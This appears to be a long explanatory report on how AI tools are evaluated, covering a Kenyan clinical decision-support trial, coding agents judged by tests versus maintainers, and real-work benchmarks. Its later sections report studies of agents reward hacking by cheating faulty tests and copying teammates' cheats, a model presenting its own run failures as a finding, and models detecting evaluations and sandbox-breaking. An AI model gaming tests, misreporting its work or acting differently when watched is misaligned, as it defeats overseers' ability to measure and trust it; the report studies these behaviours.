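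OpenAI funded the study and took part in its analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI also selected the physicians who rated the notes. Those physicians were not told which group each note came from, which limits how much these interests could have influenced the ratings but does not replace an independent trial.

### The randomized trial

Such a trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned the 103 clinicians, rather than the patients, to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

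The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

The notes were better with AI Consult, as in the earlier study. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. However, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). When adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This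 AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the group with AI Consult had eight more failures than the group without it.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with it and 585 saw one without it. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison partly reflects which clinics each group's patients visited. The table shows how this could happen, using invented numbers that give the same overall rates as the trial.

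| Treatment failures | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 2,400 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with AI Consult. The overall rate is higher with AI Consult only because most of the AI Consult patients went to Clinic A, where failure is more common.

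Adjustment makes the comparison fairer but makes the result depend on a statistical model. The model's estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, so the tool may have had no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000. The interval for the odds ratio excludes a halving of the odds, but the range for the absolute difference, which comes from a separate statistical model, includes a fall of 10 per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful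 difference would take about 139,000 people.

Better notes did not clearly lead to better management of specific conditions. The groups were similar in their use of antibiotics and malaria drugs and in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and child malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved small numbers. Antibiotic spending per patient was about 15 cents lower with AI Consult, compared with a cost of 4 cents for the model, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

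The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. Because the trial started so soon after the 2025 study, some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept habits they learned from it.

### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

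Clinicians in the trial received no extra incentives to follow the alerts, unlike those in the 2025 study. This makes the trial a better guide to ordinary use, but a clinic that coaches its staff might benefit more from the same tool.

The panel reviewed only visits with a red alert, so the 92% figure does not show which problems AI Consult missed. A correct alert can also fail to be worth the interruption. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR that the tool's recommendations were rarely wrong but helped only about half the time.

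One of the helpful alerts was a yellow one for a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. It recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A 14-day measure of treatment failure could easily miss this kind of benefit, since an undetected defect may take much longer to cause harm.

### A second examination in Nigeria

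The physicians who rated notes in Kenya had never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the rating physician also examined each patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The physician then rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

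After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Missing medicines and missing care instructions each became 2 to 3 points less common, but the plans included slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

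For 59 of the patients, academic physicians rated the same plans from the written records.

| Same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from records | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 93% | −4 points (not significant) |

Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the examining physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after the feedback, so the figures do not apply to patients in general. With only 59 patients, chance could also explain part of the difference between the two groups of physicians.

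Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The feedback changed the plans for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, and the academic physicians viewed these changes more favorably than the examining physicians did. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, but the examining physicians may have known that a patient had a more urgent problem or was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

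Laboratory tests provide a more objective check. For each condition, the table shows how the feedback changed the share of assessed patients who were tested.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested without having the condition: before feedback | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Tested without having the condition: after feedback | 48% | 11% | 13% |
| Had the condition but not tested: before feedback | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
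| Had the condition but not tested: after feedback | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

The feedback prevented some unnecessary malaria tests, but it added tests for the other two conditions without finding many more cases. Only one of the 27 added anemia tests was positive, although about 11% of the patients assessed had anemia. The feedback also did not significantly change whether patients with these conditions would have received the right treatment.

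The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations, and it rated 53% as bringing the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Based on the published counts, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations in the first group and 34% of those in the second, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad.

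Incomplete notes were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests improved, but many of its recommendations still conflicted with the physician's plan. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they might respond to the advice differently in real practice.

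### When a proxy outcome misleads

A proxy outcome is especially likely to mislead when a tool can improve it without improving care. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record. A clinician might copy in an instruction to bring a child back if the fever lasts three days, but never tell the parent. The tool would then have improved the note without changing the child's care, and someone who read only the note couldn't tell.

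Notes also leave out whatever the clinician failed to notice or ask. If a clinician never asks about chest pain and diagnoses indigestion, the note may still be consistent and earn a good rating. A language model that reads the note also lacks the missing information. A second examination of the patient, as in Nigeria, can reveal the omission.

Even an accurate proxy may say little about outcomes, because most errors in primary care do not lead to treatment failure. The expected effect on patients is roughly:

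Change in failure rate = change in error rate × extra risk of failure caused by an error

In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by about 7 percentage points. If each error raises the risk of failure by 1 percentage point, failures would fall by 0.07 percentage points, or 7 in 10,000 patients. If instead every failure results from a treatment error, and the tool prevents serious and trivial errors equally often, a 13% fall in errors would cause a 13% fall in failures. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.87, which is well within the trial's confidence interval. AI Consult could therefore have improved treatment by as much as the 2025 study suggests without the trial being able to detect a benefit to patients.

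Measures that come from patients can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 8% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. By this measure, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

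Researchers can test a proxy by checking whether patients with better-rated notes have fewer treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for their 2,000 reviewed visits within a year of publication, which would allow a first test. But at a failure rate of about 2%, those visits would include about 40 failures, enough to detect only a strong relationship.

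## Agents at work: from passing tests to usable results

AI Consult improved clinicians' notes more clearly than it improved patients' health. Similarly, code written by AI agents can pass every automatic test and still be unusable to the project that needs it. Some evaluators have measured this gap by asking the people who would receive the work whether they would accept it. Others have given agents assignments that clients had already paid people to do.

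### Tests and acceptance

A developer who wants to change a shared software project submits a pull request, which contains the proposed edits and an explanation. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the code or asks for changes.

SWE-bench Verified uses tests instead of a maintainer to judge a model's patch. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a real fix, then writes a patch. Software then runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the original fix and should now pass. The other passed before the fix and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything those tests cover.

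Besides code that runs correctly, maintainers want documentation, new tests, a consistent style and code that the next person can change easily. One task in a METR study called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The original developer called a ready-made function to count the characters, while the agent wrote a new function to find the boundaries and added several checks on the inputs. If both versions return the right text, they get the same test score, but the agent's version would leave maintainers more code to look after.

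Tests can also be too strict. Many come from the original pull request, and OpenAI points out that their writers wanted to check one specific change, so a correct patch that works differently may fail. The share of patches that a project would accept is therefore:

P(accepted) = P(passes tests) × P(accepted | passes) + P(fails tests) × P(accepted | fails)

A benchmark reports only P(passes tests). To find the other quantities, somebody has to read the patches.

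### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of this kind. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and its patches passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem.

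| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, patches that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. But four patches is a small sample. Even if maintainers would accept half of all test-passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. Both projects also have strict standards, and a private tool with one user might need much less documentation.

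A patch that nobody would merge can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. That suggests a large time saving, although the estimate is rough. METR's staff could compare the patch with the finished human solution, which a developer would not have, and the estimate excludes the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it.

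### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which the reviewers were actual maintainers. Four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, read 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. They also read 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

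The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them were already part of the project. Reviewers evidently differ, or change their minds, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rate averaged 24 points below their test score, compared with 35 points without it. The published counts imply that about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of those, or about 21% of all patches. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. This seems safe, because the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

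The comparison with human developers is not quite fair to the models, because people usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it, while each model had a single attempt. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. However, METR also made review easier for the models by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

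The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points at scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and 43 points at pytest, a testing tool. A company's own gap could easily fall outside that range.

Test scores can overstate or understate progress. The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 with Claude Opus 4, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed, because many of the newly passing patches had poor code quality. The next Anthropic model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only three more tests than Opus 4, but its code quality was clearly better.

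METR also converted both results into the length of task a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because most problems in SWE-bench Verified take people a similar amount of time. Merge rates also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference was about 10 points a year, but it shrank to 4, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

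### Freelance projects

Open-source patches are one narrow kind of work. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, requires agents to produce the complete deliverable for assignments from the freelance market, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000.

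According to The Decoder, human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare each deliverable with one from a paid professional. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they rate its work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 raised the record from 4.2% to 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Part of the rise may come from better scaffolds, the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety also upgraded when it tested Fable 5.

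The value of a given automation rate depends on how long it takes to check the work. The projects take a professional about 25 hours on average. Suppose a client needs 2 hours to judge a deliverable from an agent and has to pay for the full 25 hours whenever it fails. The average human time per project is then:

2 + (1 − automation rate) × 25 hours

At an automation rate of 2.5%, this comes to 26.4 hours, so trying the agent first wastes time. At 41.3%, it comes to 16.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. The break-even rate is 8% (2 hours divided by 25 hours). The 2-hour figure is invented. A client who could reuse parts of a failed deliverable would save more, but one who missed a serious fault could lose much more than the time saved.

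The projects also leave out some of a freelancer's job. In a review of benchmarks based on economically valuable work, Epoch AI notes that such tasks are self-contained. A freelancer often has to work out what the client wants, ask for missing files and revise the work when the client changes their mind. An agent could score 100% on the index without doing any of this.

### An organization tests its own jobs

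Epoch AI's researchers have also tried to automate their own work. In early 2026, Epoch AI proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. In the first attempt, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task taken from his job.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

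In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who checked only whether the report had a findings section would have missed the mistake.

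*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

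This does not mean Fable 5.2 is better at all kinds of work. The set has only about 11 tasks, so a 55-point difference on a single task would move the average by 5 points. Another benchmark of professional work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could reasonably choose different models.

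An agent can also have a high average score without finishing any work. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements, and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time. Its average score is 90%, but if the errors are independent, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. The freelance marketplace Upwork used a stricter rule than an average when it tested agents on 322 jobs that people had already completed for clients. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* explains that expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent failed the job if it missed a single critical one.

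The table compares the grading in these evaluations.

| Evaluation | Source of the work | Basis for the grade | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Merged pull requests | Automatic tests | Share of patches that pass every test |
| METR's 2026 review | The same pull requests | Maintainers' decisions | Share of patches they would merge, adjusted for their strictness |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Evaluators' comparison with a professional's work | Share of projects at least as good |
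| Epoch AI's work tests | Its employees' own tasks | Grading by hand against staff standards | Average share of requirements met |
| Upwork's test | Completed client jobs | Criteria written by expert freelancers | Share of jobs with no critical failure |

Fable 5.2 scored 41% on the Remote Labor Index and 82% on Epoch AI's tests. A deliverable that falls slightly short of the professional standard gets no credit on the index but might get 90% in Epoch AI's tests, so the scores don't show that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at the kind of work Epoch AI tests.

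### Do agents make developers faster?

Meeting these standards doesn't guarantee that an agent's output will save its user much time, and output that fails all of them can still be useful in that way. Measuring the time saved requires an experiment with the people who use the agent.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so a survey would have indicated that AI saved them time.

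The 18 tasks in METR's first comparison came from projects in this trial. METR suggests that the missing documentation, tests and formatting help explain why a model that could often write working code did not make the developers faster. The explanation fits both results, though neither study tested it directly.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI among developers who had returned from the original trial, and about 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem the original trial had largely avoided. Some refused to join, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. This probably removed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so METR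 thought the true benefit was likely to be larger and began redesigning the experiment.

Later studies measured the output of many more developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging evidence about quality, since worse code should have been reversed more often. But developers who know that their employer is counting pull requests can split one change into two, and the reversal rate misses faults that nobody noticed or considered serious enough to justify undoing the change.

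Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software production and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If the two figures describe the same developers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 = 2.15). Some of that extra activity may have improved the releases. The download figures are little evidence that users wanted more software, but people can also benefit from improvements to programs they already have.

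### When review limits output

Work that has to pass through several stages can move no faster than the slowest one:

Finished changes per week = the smallest weekly capacity of any stage

Suppose a company has separate staff for writing, review and release, and AI makes writing five times as fast.

| Changes per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 50 |
| Review | 12 | 12 |
| Testing and release | 15 | 15 |
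| Finished changes | 10 | 12 |

Coding activity rises by 400%, but finished work rises by only 20%. If the developers keep writing at full speed, the review queue grows by 38 changes every week. Making the agent even faster would lengthen the queue without increasing finished work.

The result can be worse if reviewers send more work back. In the table, every change passes its first review. If only half of the agent's changes pass each time, and a repeat review takes as long as the first, each finished change needs two reviews on average. The reviewers can then complete 6 changes a week, fewer than the company finished before it had the agent. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged a little under 40% of test-passing patches at first review, so a pass rate of one half is plausible for models of that generation.

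Companies can avoid much of this by reorganizing. Suppose each change originally took 5 hours to write, 2 to review and 1 to release. The three teams in the table then have 89 working hours a week between them. Once writing takes 1 hour, a change needs 4 hours in total, and the company could finish about 22 a week if developers spent their spare time on review and release. This is almost twice as many as the same agent and staff could finish under the original division of labor. An evaluation that measured only the agent would give the same result for both arrangements.

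A company could also use AI to review the code. That would raise the capacity of the slowest stage, but it would help less if the reviewing model missed the same errors that the coding model made. The bottleneck might then move to a stage that code review can't speed up, such as deciding what customers need.

### The cost of testing on real work

Evaluations like these cost much more than running tests. METR had to pay maintainers by the hour, and the Remote Labor Index had to collect hundreds of professional projects. People then have to inspect another set of deliverables for every new model. METR does not advise against using the cheaper automatic tests to compare models.

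Human judgment also introduces errors. If maintainers reject almost a third of the patches that their own projects have merged, a model's score depends partly on who reviews its work. The Remote Labor Index uses evaluators other than the original clients, who might have been easier or harder to please. Reviewers who recognize an agent's style may judge its work differently even if nobody tells them who did it.

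Repeating the tests is also difficult. In METR's first comparison, the agent found the original developer's solution online several times, and METR had to discard those runs. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the tests useful for finding what models can't yet do, but it leaves some of the models' successes out of the average. It also makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on any task.

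Evaluators can reduce the amount of human review by running automatic tests on everything and having people read a random sample of the work that passes. With a sample of 100 patches, the estimated acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found. Language models might do some of the reading, and METR thinks the gap will be less lasting if models can judge qualities such as documentation well. The latest evidence is discouraging, since Hong found in Epoch AI's tests that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

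The gap between test scores and usable work may nevertheless be closing quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making step it removed from its tests. Hong and colleagues expect AI to have much larger economic effects as it reaches the human standard on more tasks, because people can then stop checking and repairing every result. They caution that a score of 65% does not mean models have overcome 65% of the difficulty, since the requirements they still fail may be the hardest.

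For software, repeating METR's maintainer review with models from late 2026 would provide the most direct evidence. If the gap between test scores and maintainer approval narrowed from 24 points to 5, a test score would be a reasonable guide to what those projects could use. If the gap stayed the same while test scores rose, the extra passing patches would mostly add to the reviewers' work.

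## Safety behavior that depends on the deployment

An agent can do a job to a client's satisfaction and still break a rule or cause harm. Developers test models for such behavior before release, but the results may not hold once a company gives the model tools, permissions, other agents to work with and people to review its output. Some of the change in behavior is deliberate. For example, Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organizations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. A test of the underlying model alone would give the same result for both.

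### Why a model can't judge every request

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. In one of their examples, phishing, an email that asks an employee to open a file before a deadline looks like ordinary office email. The harm comes from the file, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

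Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defenses against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also think misuse is easier to catch afterward by reviewing accounts, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one user, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content such as sexual images of children, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse some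 requests. They differ mainly in how many harms they expect to resemble phishing, where the model lacks the information that determines whether a request is harmful.

### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Alignment is how well an AI's behavior fits the goals and rules that people set. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express its dependence on the deployment as a formula:

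B = f(M, S, C)

An AI system's behavior in use depends on the model, the scaffold and interface, and the context, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model. One sends a patient's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other has the model first ask about medical history, medicines and allergies. The second system is clearly safer, but a test of the model alone can't distinguish the two. Listing these factors doesn't show how much the model matters, though. If a model behaved almost the same way with every scaffold, testing it alone would still predict its behavior well.

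Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to find out what existing tests cover. Two trained coders from outside the research team read each benchmark's documentation and scored it on eight dimensions. A benchmark received 2 on a dimension if it explicitly measured the behavior, 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and 0 otherwise. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. The table shows how many benchmarks received each score.

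| Dimension | Measured | Partly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying vague requests | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Letting the user steer the process | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Building shared understanding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Sharing the work of correcting errors | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 1 | 1 | 14 |
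| Realistic workflow and oversight | 1 | 10 | 5 |

More realistic data alone would not fill these gaps. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real chatbot conversations, but it evaluates only a single response, so it received a 0 on six of the eight dimensions.

The audit may slightly exaggerate the gaps. The coders disagreed in eight cases, and the final score was the lower one in seven of them, including the only case in which either coder gave any credit for helping the user check the answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this rule conservative, but it favors their conclusion that coverage is poor. The audit is more informative about chatbots than about agents, because TAU-bench is the only one of the 16 benchmarks that tests tool-using agents.

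Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the missing measurements would matter. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions, each with four different system prompts (standing instructions that the deployer writes). One prompt was plain. Another, the verification prompt, required the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders scored each of the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which prompt had produced it. On the 12 questions that left out important details, the average scores with the plain prompt were 1.25 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.33 for GPT-4o. With the verification prompt, Claude's average rose to the maximum of 2.00, GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 and Llama's fell to 0.50.

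A buyer who compared the models using the plain prompt would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a system that uses the verification prompt. Claude's result is too large to be chance, but Llama's fall could be, because each average covers only 12 responses. GPT-4o's lack of response to the verification prompt is odd, because a sample conversation in the same paper shows it following such a prompt well. The test had no users, so it measured whether answers contained checking aids, not whether anyone used them.

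A deployment can make a model's behavior safer as well as less safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that a simpler test gives only an upper bound on alignment in use, but their results contradict this, since Claude did far better with the verification prompt than with the plain one.

### Cheating in groups of agents

None of the audit's dimensions covers contact with other AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that such contact can drastically change behavior, even when every agent has the relevant rule in its instructions. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down each design and analysis beforehand.

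Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Agents that broke these rules to pass the faulty test were reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

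Agents in teams could also open a file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have led to both more cheats in the file and more cheating afterward. Vaid controlled for this in other experiments by planting a cheat and changing one condition at a time. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model behind most of the agents. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

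| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

Seeing teammates' work explains only part of the rise in cheating from 7% to 96%. The sentence about acceptance had raised cheating to 44% before agents saw anyone else's work. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of the labels. A teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

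Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much less well after the software had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was labeled "accepted" and 20% if it had no label. When the networks moved to a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

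A test of one agent would miss most of this because it contains no teammates' work to copy. A low rate of cheating by single agents is also less reassuring in a large group, where one cheat may be enough to start the spread. If agents cheat independently with probability p, the chance of at least one cheat among n agents is:

P(at least one cheat) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1%, a group of 256 agents would have a 92% chance of producing at least one cheat.

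Single-agent tests could make the wrong model look safer. With no cheats in the file, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 58%.

These experiments show that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads in companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Real projects usually have many tests that an honest agent can pass, which would give agents less reason to cheat.

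### When a model suspects a test

Adding teammates makes a test more like real use, but a model may still suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

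Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 40% of test cases, the measured rate of misbehavior is 3%. If it suspects a test in 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model is no safer in use. A developer could easily mistake that drop for the result of better training.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic measured such suspicion in Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity to review transcripts of safety audits, and a judge model then scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer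 or less safe, or by how much. The 43% is therefore not a rate of hidden misbehavior, and some of the choices may have been harmless.

Some evidence suggests the effect can be small. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behavior so far. That result may not apply to more capable models. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested, so counting the transcripts that mention a test would underestimate how often it was aware.

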